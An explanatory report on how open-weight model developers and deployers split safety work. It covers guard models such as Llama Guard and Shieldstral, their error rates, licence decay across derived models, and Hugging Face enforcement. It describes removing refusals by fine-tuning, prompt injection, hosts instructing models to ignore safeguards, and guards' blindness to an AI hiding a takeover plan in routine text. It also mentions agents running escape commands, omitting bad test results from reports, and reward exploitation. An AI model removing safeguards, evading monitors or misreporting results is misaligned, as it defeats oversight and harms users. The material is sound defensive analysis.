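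DeepSeek has acted as a downstream fine-tuner as well. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on 800,000 examples produced with R1, and released them. It did not put them through reinforcement learning, the stage in which it had rewarded R1 for harmless answers, and left that stage to "the broader research community". The choice is understandable, because DeepSeek wanted to show that small models can learn to reason from a larger one. But a deployer could not assume that one of these models was as safe as R1, and would have had to test it.

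In the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to take machines past human ability on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics. They call the method's future on tasks without a reliable check an open challenge, because a model may learn to exploit whatever is scoring it. They discuss this as a limit on capability, but it also limits safety training, and deployers can't be expected to solve it with a keyword list. DeepSeek encountered the problem in the training stage that rewarded harmlessness, which it cut short.

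### DeepSeek's general statements and its 2026 card

DeepSeek says in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a public explanation of its models, that it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its pre-training data. In later training, it adds specially written safety data to "align the model with human values", and it mentions red-teaming and safety assessments. Its position on misuse is close to Mensch's, that technology is neutral and risks arise from how people apply it. This is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, because a model trained to follow particular values is not a neutral tool.

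DeepSeek released its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 24 April 2026. In the model card, DeepSeek (2026) describes the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but reports no safety evaluation and gives deployers no safety advice. Customers of DeepSeek's own interface must accept its terms of service, but people who download the weights need only follow the MIT software licence, which is short and permissive.

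The card and the public explanation share several paragraphs about training data almost word for word, but only the explanation includes the passages on filtering out hate speech and on safety data. DeepSeek probably hasn't abandoned these practices, and it published a separate technical report on V4. Still, a deployer who relied on the card would find less about safety than in R1's paper from the year before, even though V4 is more capable. DeepSeek released an updated V4-Pro in August, again under the MIT licence, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026).

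### Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Meta have both tested models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In DeepSeek's tests, Qwen2.5 averaged 95.3 on the six public benchmarks, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of jailbreaks. The newer Qwen3.6-27B did worst of the three models in the test of planted instructions that Meta ran for its Muse Glimmer card. A model can be good at refusing harmful questions and still be easy to hijack when it works as an agent, so a deployer should test for both. These results don't show who Alibaba thinks should do the safety work.

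Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives dozens of capability scores and has no safety section.

Moonshot does mention safeguards in its footnotes, to explain other companies' scores. Its coding benchmark includes some cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot notes that on 13 of the 80 tasks Fable 5's safeguards handed the work to a less capable model, that Fable 5 refused one more, and that ten attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol triggered OpenAI's cyber protections. It gives no equivalent count for K3. This caveat about the comparison is fair, since a model can't score on a task it declines. The notes also show that Moonshot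 had a record of refusals on dangerous-looking work and could have reported K3's own.

According to Forkast, an outside assessment found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent" the model from attempting cyber exploitation, and that K3 helped develop exploits without objecting.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires users to obey the law but has no list of forbidden uses. Its more detailed conditions concern commercial use and branding. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially, and a product with more than 100 million monthly users must display the name "Kimi K3". Moonshot disclaims liability for the model's output as well as for the software.

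None of this is a theory of responsibility like Mensch's. Moonshot published a technical report with the weights, and the model card's omission of safety work doesn't show that the company did none. It would also be wrong to generalise about Chinese developers, since Z.ai has published a risk framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI.

### Thinking Machines assumes that refusals will fail

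Thinking Machines Lab, the American company led by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is focusing on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company also used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training, which shows that a developer can be downstream of another developer before anyone deploys its own model.

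Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* agrees with Mistral that people doing a job often know best what an AI should do for them, but it reaches a different conclusion about safety. It argues that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe, and it doesn't count refusals as a lasting safeguard because anyone can fine-tune a downloaded model to remove them. It therefore says the developer should find out what the model can do once the refusals are gone.

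Thinking Machines' own staff tested Inkling and a smaller version for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful answers to text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations then tried to provoke bad behaviour. One of them, Apollo Research, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated, so the testing covered misalignment as well as misuse.

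For the third test, Thinking Machines used an approach that OpenAI had developed. Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of both models to comply with harmful requests and measured how well they performed on dangerous tasks. The copies did about as well as existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This is a much better basis for a decision than counting refusals, but the conclusion depends on which models are already available. If each developer asks only whether its model adds to the danger from those models, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone else. Moonshot released K3 twelve days after Inkling, so a company making the same comparison in August would have had a more capable model as its baseline. Thinking Machines recognises that it will have to change its approach as its models get closer to the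 frontier.

For more dangerous models, it proposes widening access in stages. A company might first let selected defenders use the model through a monitored interface to find and patch weaknesses. It could then open the interface to the public, or let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, where it can still watch for misuse and revoke access. The company would release the weights only if the evidence supported doing so, and might never release the weights of some models.

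The proposal keeps the developer in charge for longer than Mensch's does, but it still relies on outsiders. Thinking Machines says most of the necessary work happens outside its lab, and plans to fund some of it through grants. It also hopes developers can remove dangerous biological knowledge from training data without harming models' general ability, but calls this an open research question.

Thinking Machines admits it has not decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready, and it promises a more detailed framework. The essay gives no scores from the company's tests, and the model's documentation doesn't fill all of these gaps. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that the model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories and that the training-data document was almost empty.

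### Stated positions and silences

Mensch and Thinking Machines have each taken a position that others can dispute. Readers can't infer a position from a model card with no safety section, because the developer may think safety is the deployer's job, may have reported its tests elsewhere, or may not have run any. The last column of the table lists gaps in particular documents.

| Developer | Safety work before release | Left to deployers | Left unsaid |
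|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Safety training, red-teaming and risk evaluations | Content policy, filters and tests for each application | How it trained Muse Spark Open differently, in the announcement |
| Mistral | Promises to screen training data and test models for child abuse material | Safety of the application, as Mensch argued in 2023 | Any safety results for Medium 3.5, and the promised child safety section, in the Hugging Face card |
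| DeepSeek | Filters training data, adds safety data and red-teams | A risk control system like its own, in its advice for R1 | Safety results and advice to deployers, in the V4 card |
| Moonshot | None described in the K3 card | Obeying the law, under the K3 licence | K3's own refusals, and any safety advice, in the card |
| Thinking Machines | Internal and outside tests, including tests with refusals removed | Much of the work of defending against misuse, with some support | Test scores, in its essay; it openly leaves its release thresholds undecided |

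## How do Llama Guard and similar safety tools work?

DeepSeek published the instructions for its filter and left deployers to build their own copies. Meta has offered a finished filter, Llama Guard, since December 2023. A deployer runs it alongside the customer-facing model, as Meta advised for Llama.

### Purple Llama

Llama Guard was one of the first parts of Purple Llama, a Meta project that collects safety tools and tests for people who build on open models. Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* explains that the name comes from cybersecurity, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and a purple team does both.

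The project started with a testing tool, CyberSec Eval, and a defensive tool, Llama Guard, according to Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023). CyberSec Eval measures how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. Meta's first tests found meaningful risks of both kinds. A deployer would use CyberSec Eval to choose or adjust a model, then run Llama Guard for as long as the product is in use.

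In *Announcing Purple Llama*, Willison complained that Meta offered almost nothing against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Meta mentioned it once, in the Responsible Use Guide, and described it incorrectly. Willison thought prompt injection mattered far more than either topic CyberSec Eval covers, and guessed that Meta, like everyone else, didn't know how to fix it.

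Meta later added several tools, some of which address that complaint:

- **Code Shield** (April 2024) scans the code a model writes and can block insecure code before anyone runs it.
- **Prompt Guard** (July 2024) is a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Meta released a second version in 2025.
- **Later editions of CyberSecEval** (2024 and 2025) test for prompt injection, among other things, and for a model's skill at attacking and defending computer systems.
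- **LlamaFirewall** (April 2025) lets a deployer run Prompt Guard 2, Code Shield and a check on an agent's reasoning together.

Willison's guess has been fairly accurate. In Meta's 2026 tests of Muse Glimmer, planted instructions still succeeded more than a quarter of the time.

### What goes in and what comes out

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how Meta made the first version by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model. Because the result is still a language model, a deployer operates it by sending it a prompt, which has four parts:

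1. **The task.** The prompt specifies whether to check the user's messages or the assistant's.
2. **The policy.** This is a numbered list of forbidden categories, with a description of what each one covers.
3. **The conversation.** It can be a single question or a long exchange.
4. **The output format.** The first line must be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories.

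The original policy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning.

In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard outputs "safe" when its task is to check the user, and "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning when its task is to check the assistant. Checking them separately lets a deployer withhold the answer without accusing the user of wrongdoing.

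Llama Guard also provides a score. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible token before writing the next one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as a measure of how likely the message is to break the policy. The deployer chooses the threshold at which messages are blocked. A message that scores 0.62 is blocked if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

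A deployer can check questions, answers or both. Meta compares these options in its Llama Guard 4 model card. Checking the question stops a bad request before the main model processes it. Checking only the answer lets the main model respond safely to a worrying question, for example by directing a suicidal user to a helpline. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking questions prevented more violations than checking answers, but it also led to more refusals.

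### How Meta trained Llama Guard

To build Llama Guard's training data, Inan and colleagues took opening questions from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had tried to provoke bad behaviour. They had a Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some not. Meta's red team then labelled each question and each answer as safe or unsafe and recorded the category.

Llama Guard's dataset had 13,997 labelled examples, and Meta kept a quarter of them for testing. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 questions about criminal planning but only 166 about weapons and 89 about suicide and self-harm. Training took 500 steps on a single machine with eight chips, so a university group could repeat it.

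Meta also wanted Llama Guard to apply the policy in its prompt instead of one it had memorised. For some training examples, the team deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe". For example, a description of a drug deal is "unsafe" under a policy that forbids help with drugs but "safe" under one that covers only weapons.

A deployer can therefore edit the list of categories. Inan and colleagues tried this on a test set that OpenAI had built around its own categories. They measured performance across all thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 when the prompt also included a few examples of each category. OpenAI's own moderation tool scored 0.856. Llama Guard's categories are less fixed than critics sometimes suggest, although changing them made only a small difference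 in this test.

### From six categories to fourteen

| Version | Released | Built from | Categories | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6 | English text |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 11 | A list based on one from MLCommons |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14 | Eight languages, web search and code tools |
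| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion | 14 | Images |

For the second version, Meta adopted most of the categories from MLCommons, the industry group whose list it also recommends to deployers. The first version had an F1 score of only 0.665 on a test of the new list, compared with 0.915 for the second. F1 combines the share of harmful messages that a guard detects with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Meta attributes the low score to the longer list, which the first version had not been trained on.

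An overall score can hide large differences between categories. In Meta's test, Llama Guard 2 missed 4.2% of answers about violent crimes, but 26.7% of those about child exploitation and 27.7% of those about self-harm. A deployer building a service for teenagers would care much more about the last two figures than the average.

Meta left elections and defamation out of Llama Guard 2 because judging answers in those categories requires current facts, such as the correct polling date. Meta added both categories to Llama Guard 3, along with abuse of code-running tools, but still recommends more complex systems for products where such errors would be serious.

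Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of harmful English answers in Meta's test and wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless ones. In other languages, it caught 80.5% of harmful answers. When the assistant was using tools, the guard wrongly flagged 17.6% of harmless answers.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 from Llama 4 Scout. Each relevant layer in Scout has one section that processes all input and sixteen specialised sections that the model uses selectively. Meta removed the specialised sections and fine-tuned the rest on text and images.

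### Writing the policy at run time

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single list of categories can suit every product and that most guards have to be retrained when the list changes.

Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, uses a yes-or-no question instead of the list. The deployer sends it the question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", along with the text or image to check and an instruction about the setting and how strict to be. The model has three billion parameters and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

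The score comes from the first token, as it does in Llama Guard. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, take the numbers that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before it answers, z(yes) and z(no), and ignore every other token:

score = exp(z(yes)) / (exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no)))

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If the "yes" number is 2 higher, the score is about 0.88. Mistral's default threshold is 0.5.

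Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples, nearly four thousand times as many as Meta collected for the first Llama Guard. Most came from public datasets with incompatible labels, which Mistral converted into questions and answers. To make Shieldstral attend to the exact question, Mistral then used another language model to rewrite harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a similar one. In one example from Mistral's test, the question is whether a passage about a kidnapping describes deliberate physical harm. The test treats "no" as the correct answer, though a reasonable person might hesitate.

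Calvi and colleagues tested whether Shieldstral could apply unfamiliar policies by writing 52 narrow categories that did not match the training categories one for one. Shieldstral's F1 score was 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also accepts a written policy, scored 94.1%, but it is slower because it has 20 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The two models tied at 84.9% on ordinary text benchmarks.

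Llama Guard 4 scored higher than Shieldstral on content promoting suicide, which has its own category on Meta's list (97.8% against 91.1%). On personal attacks, which Meta's list covers only if they are defamatory or target a group trait such as religion, Llama Guard 4 scored 1.0% and Shieldstral 94.0%. A deployer whose concerns match Meta's categories may lose little by using the list, but one running a school forum would probably want to ask about bullying directly.

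Shieldstral also has drawbacks. A deployer with ten separate concerns must either run it ten times on each message or combine them in one broad question. The deployer also has to write the questions, and badly worded ones will produce bad decisions. In Mistral's tests, performance varied widely between languages. Shieldstral's F1 score on prompts was 91.4% in English but 55.5% in Indonesian, while Llama Guard 4 scored 56.9% in English and 42.8% in Indonesian.

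Mistral also sells a moderation service, which it runs on its own servers. Mistral (2024) launched the service with nine categories, including unqualified advice and personal information as well as the usual harms. The current version adds a category for jailbreaks, and Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains how to set a separate threshold for each category. The built-in guardrails that Mistral recommends check only the user's request. A deployer that wants to check the model's answer must send it to the moderation service separately.

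### What independent tests found

Most of the figures so far come from the companies that made the guards. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on about 200 items, half of them harmful, from each of six public benchmarks. The guard missed 34.5% of the harmful items.

Hu also asked six ordinary chat models to do the same job. On average they wrongly flagged 32.9% of harmless items, a larger share than Llama Guard 3 did. Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from the same base model as Llama Guard 3, missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of harmless ones, though its figures include a seventh benchmark, about everyday morality. Meta's training of Llama Guard 3 therefore seems to have greatly reduced false alarms while making the model miss many more harmful items.

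*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a larger comparison of 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guards. They tested the systems on questions, using 1,100 harmful prompts in eleven categories and 300 harmless ones, and on answers, using 1,000 harmful question-answer pairs and 300 harmless ones. They ran these tests five times. They excluded borderline questions, so the task should have been fairly easy.

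Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% of the harmful questions and 82.3% of the harmful answers. The best guard on harmful questions was Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which caught 94.9% of them and 95.8% of the harmful answers. Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model from Mistral, caught 92.9% of the harmful questions when simply asked whether each one was harmful. It was less precise on answers, wrongly flagging 6.9% of the harmless ones.

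Ministral had scored even higher in an early run, at about 97%. Waibl and colleagues doubted this score because a model derived from one of Mistral's had written some of the test questions. When they had a different model paraphrase those questions, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while other systems' scores hardly changed. A guard can apparently score higher when test questions are in the writing style of a related model, which is a good reason to distrust small differences on tests that AI systems helped to write.

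| Guard and test | Harmful content caught | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, English answers, Meta's 2024 test | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, English answers, Meta's 2025 test | 65% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3, Hu | 65.5% | Below 32.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, English answers, Meta's 2025 test | 69% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4, questions, Waibl and colleagues | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, answers, Waibl and colleagues | 82.3% | 2.7% |

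The results of Meta's two tests of Llama Guard 3 differ more from each other than Meta's results differ from outsiders'. In the 2025 test Meta gave every category equal weight, so rare categories counted for more, which may explain part of the drop. Meta also reasonably argues that comparisons are unfair when a test uses a different policy from the guard's. For example, one prompt from Waibl and colleagues asks how to make people feel inadequate, which is nasty but breaks none of Meta's fourteen rules. But a deployer's customers won't keep to Meta's categories either, so I expect results nearer 70% than 93% in practice.

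Guards also differ in the kind of error they make most often. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 of them on users' prompts, models' written reasoning and final answers. Versions 1, 3 and 4 of Llama Guard mostly erred by missing harmful content, while version 2 mostly erred by blocking harmless content, even though Meta had measured a false-alarm rate of only 4% for it. Deployers therefore can't rely on a guard's reputation for being lenient or strict and need to test it on their own traffic.

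Dedicated jailbreak detectors did worse. Every one that Waibl and colleagues tested wrongly flagged more than 25% of harmless requests with unusual, jailbreak-like wording, though the figure for Prompt Guard 2 is less certain because it comes from many variations on one harmless sentence. Both Prompt Guard models tested caught less than 7% of attacks on two of the attack types. Results were better for injected instructions. PIGuard, another small detector, caught 92.1% of them and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts.

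### A million requests

Error rates like these are hard to interpret without knowing how much of a service's traffic is harmful. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its guard catches 85% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The guard stops 850 harmful requests and misses 150. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 1%. Of the 10,840 requests it blocks, only 850, or about 8%, are harmful.

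The general formula is:

share of blocked requests that are harmful = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of all requests that are harmful, r is the share of harmful requests the guard catches, and f is the share of harmless requests it flags. On a test set that is half harmful, p is 0.5, and about 99% of the same guard's flags would be correct. Mistral reports that 80% to 100% of its moderation service's warnings are correct, depending on the category, but it measured this on an internal test set. A deployer whose customers rarely ask for anything harmful should expect a much lower figure.

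Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports how many harmful prompts in specialised fields Llama Guard 3 catches at two settings. With the threshold high enough to flag only 1% of harmless prompts, it catches 35.5% of the harmful ones. With a lower threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, it catches 50.6%. Applied to the same million requests, those rates give:

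| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 355 | 506 |
| Harmful requests missed | 645 | 494 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 3.4% | 1.0% |

The lower threshold catches 151 more harmful requests but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 265 for each additional harmful request caught. That might be a good trade if the harmful requests are about culturing a virus, but a bad one if they are about song lyrics. Hu makes the same point by weighting misses relative to false alarms. If both errors have equal weight and no more than 5% of content is harmful, the model that scores best in Hu's comparison misses 54% of harmful content, because it raises so few false alarms.

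Instead of blocking the 10,840 flagged requests in the first example, a deployer could send them to a slower and more accurate model, much as DeepSeek uses a keyword list to pick out suspicious conversations and sends them to V3. This would reduce the false alarms, but it would not catch the 150 harmful requests that the first guard missed.

Even after a perfect test result, a deployer can be unsure how many harmless requests a safety tool will block. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless questions in Waibl and colleagues' test, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, it would block about 13,000 of every million harmless requests.

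### Content and aims

A guard receives text or an image, along with a policy, and judges the content against that policy. It has no access to the calculations inside the model that wrote the answer. Mistral's documentation includes a test message proposing to "start planning how we are going to take over the world", which scores 0.97 for dangerous and criminal content. The service receives only the words, so it would give them the same score whether they came from a teenager, a novelist or an AI system that had such a plan. If an AI system had such a plan but wrote only about routine work, its messages would presumably score close to zero.

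Some misaligned behaviour does appear in a model's output. Meta's category for abuse of code-running tools includes attempts to escape a restricted environment or gain extra privileges. A guard with that category might have flagged some of the commands that OpenAI's experimental agents used in July 2026, even though no user had asked for an attack. But none of Meta's fourteen categories covers an agent that leaves bad test results out of a report to its supervisors.

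Shieldstral's flexible policies don't remove this limit. A deployer could use it to check whether an assistant is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, but its result would depend on the same text that a human supervisor could read. Waibl and colleagues based part of their test on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names four systemic risks. They tested guards on three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) but considered the fourth, loss of control, not applicable to tools of this kind.

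LlamaFirewall's reasoning check, which Meta released as an experimental feature, comes closer to assessing an agent's aims. It uses a language model to compare the agent's written reasoning and actions with what the user asked for, mainly to detect agents that an attacker has diverted. It can work only if the agent's written reasoning reflects why it acts and the checking model can follow that reasoning.

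## Who takes on the safety work after release, in practice and in law?

Meta told deployers to write a content policy, install filters and report problems, but it had no way to check whether they did. Researchers have gathered little evidence since then. They have asked deployers how much they care about safety and traced which licences they display, but nobody appears to have counted how many products built on open-weight models run a guard model.

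### What deployers do

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, surveyed its members on the state of safety work in 2024. Spisak, Greco and colleagues describe it as a survey of 100 members but report 110 responses. Respondents rated their concern about safety in their applications at about 8 out of 10, citing legal reasons first, then regulation, then customer satisfaction. Two-thirds had not seen a use too risky to deploy. Respondents distrusted current benchmarks, so they mainly wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming and better guardrails.

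About half the respondents worked at large companies, which made up only 19% of the Alliance's membership. OpenAI's GPT models and Llama were the most popular, so many respondents used closed models at least some of the time. Respondents could also say that safety matters without doing any safety work. The requests are more informative because they suggest that deployers who wanted to do that work weren't satisfied with the tools they had.

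The closest thing to a count of safeguards in use covers Spaces, the small applications that people run on Hugging Face's site. In a letter to the company, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress cites a review of nearly 500 Spaces for image tools. Only 3% showed evidence of moderating their output, and none moderated the prompts or images that users submitted. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, adds that seven of nine leading tools would undress a woman in an image in response to a plain prompt. Many Spaces are hobby projects, so the 3% figure is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. But the people running these Spaces had all made a model available to the public, and Meta and Mistral expect deployers to add safeguards at that point.

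SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* covers a different group, people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Working with the company Censys, SentinelLABS scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,108 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running such models. Ollama is private by default, so someone had changed a setting on each machine. Nearly half offered tools, which can let a model run code or contact other systems. At least 201 used standard instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards, and the true number is probably higher because the scan detected only instructions that a machine disclosed.

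SentinelLABS did not look for guard models, and people who leave a machine open to strangers are likely to be more careless than most, so we can't infer from the scan how a typical deployer behaves. The scan does show how little anyone could do about careless deployers. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the machines, and a security team often can't find the owner of a computer in somebody's home.

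Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) found that more than half of organisations building with AI have deployed agent software with cloud permissions and no guardrails. This is weak evidence that deployers of open-weight models do worse than others, because the figure isn't specific to those models and Orca sells cloud security.

There is some reason to expect that deployers would find safety work harder with open models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Of those using open models, 51% ran them in a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers using open models complained mostly about deployment, scaling and maintenance, and seldom about performance. Large companies were much more likely than small ones to get closed models into production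 (73% against 54%), but for open models the gap was only four percentage points. SlashData infers that money and expertise are not the main obstacle. Deployers therefore have to divide their attention between safety filters and operational work that even large companies struggle to finish.

Mozilla, which ran the survey with SlashData, estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Much of the difference is money that deployers save. They could spend some of it on red teams and filters, but nobody has measured whether they do.

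### How far a use restriction travels

Writing a licence costs less than red-teaming a model, and Meta's Llama licences require anyone who redistributes a model to pass on the terms. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether restrictions on harmful use stay visible as people build new models from existing ones.

The researchers collected records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about a million links between a model and one derived from it. They then used a program to search each licence for restrictions on harmful uses. In a check against 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, 96% of the restrictions the program flagged were real, and it found 91% of those present. The researchers traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with such restrictions, through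 up to ten steps of derivation.

A step is any act of derivation. If a volunteer fine-tunes a Llama model, a second person merges the result with another model, and a third compresses it to fit a laptop, the laptop version is three steps from Meta's. Xu and colleagues found that the share of descendants still showing a restriction falls by half every 1.31 steps. If the curve starts at 100%, the share left after h steps is:

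share still showing a restriction = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Most people using the laptop version would see no mention of Meta's list of forbidden uses.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often a careful outsider could work out from public records which terms apply to a model. An outsider could do so for 38% of models after one step, around half after two to four steps, and 9% after seven. When the terms could not be worked out, the licence information was usually missing. In other cases the model had a licence but one of its ancestors did not, so its status was unclear.

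Openness alone doesn't explain the loss of restrictions. For comparison, the researchers followed restrictive licences through Python software packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form. The researchers' measure of restrictiveness fell from 1.00 to 0.42 over two steps but then levelled off. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but somebody has to copy the restrictions by hand.

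Hugging Face could require uploaders to supply the missing information, and Xu and colleagues simulated several such rules. Making each model inherit its parents' terms had no effect until the platform enforced the rule on more than half of the models with missing licences, because in many family trees no ancestor had declared any terms. Requiring everyone to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default, worked better. With 75% enforcement, four-fifths of models became impossible to check after about twenty steps instead of seven.

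These figures describe only what people can see. A restriction may bind someone who has never seen it, or be unenforceable even if it is visible. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that many such terms would hold up in court, partly because copyright may not protect model weights.

Most popular models have no such restrictions in the first place. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have standard permissive licences and 17.8% have custom licences with a use policy. It also argues that Apache 2.0, the licence Meta chose for Muse Glimmer, does not legally allow limits on downstream use.

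### The wider community

Mistral asked "the community" for guardrails in 2023, and DeepSeek left a stage of training to the community in 2025. Several organizations now do community safety work, and the developers' own staff are prominent in them.

The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety met in San Francisco in November 2024, with more than 45 participants, after six weeks of preparation. Mozilla and Columbia University paid for it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) presents the results: a research agenda, a catalogue of tools for each stage of building a product, and a survey of content filters. Its authors include employees of Meta, Mistral, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, as well as academics and campaigners.

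François and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that leave safety work to deployers, argue that openness helps safety because outsiders can examine a model and people in different cultures can set their own limits. But they also acknowledge that safety tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, which makes them harder to use. They say this affects deployers of open models most, because closed models usually come with some filters built in.

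Their research priorities are public participation, better content filters, shared infrastructure, safeguards for agents and broader lists of harms. Progress on these would help the clinic or the bank, but none of them is a method for supervising systems more capable than people.

The AI Alliance has published its survey and a list of open tools, and it is defining a standard set of software for safety evaluations. Meta and IBM lead its safety group. The list includes Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, so much of the community's toolkit comes from companies that also release models. These companies deserve credit for that, but it weakens the idea that a large independent community will fill the gaps developers leave.

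ROOST, a non-profit that launched in February 2025, has produced working software. Osprey, which began at the chat company Discord, helps a platform's staff investigate abuse and apply rules automatically. Coop organises the cases that human moderators review. ROOST also worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, the guard model that narrowly beat Shieldstral at applying unfamiliar policies. These tools suit an online platform that already has moderators better than they suit a three-person company.

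The Open Secure AI Alliance appeared in July 2026 and is too new to judge by its results. Gartner's *Open Secure AI Alliance Highlights Trade-Offs of Open-Weight Models for CISOs* (2026), written for heads of corporate security, says the alliance presents open-weight models as an alternative to closed ones for cybersecurity. Gartner adds that companies would have to manage hosting and the risk of rogue agents themselves.

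### What a host can enforce

Hugging Face has more power over open-weight models than any of these bodies, because most people get their copies from it. It can delete a model and, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, suspend or close an account.

Hugging Face has also enforced other people's licences. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how it removed a fine-tuned model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a clause in the licence of a project that the model was built on, and judged that people were plainly using the model for political purposes. The upstream restriction was enforced against a derivative only because somebody complained and Hugging Face could still find the clause.

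Enforcement against dangerous models has been patchy. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", meaning somebody had removed their safeguards. The site's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that in early October the site took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. The account that had posted it still offered other models, including a GLM-5.3 version that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

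Hugging Face has difficulty deciding which unrestricted models to remove. Security researchers use such models to study attacks, and a model that answers every question isn't necessarily designed for crime. The advertisement for the model it removed made that decision easy. But an uploader can publish the same file with a blander description, and Hugging Face can't test all of the more than two million models it hosts.

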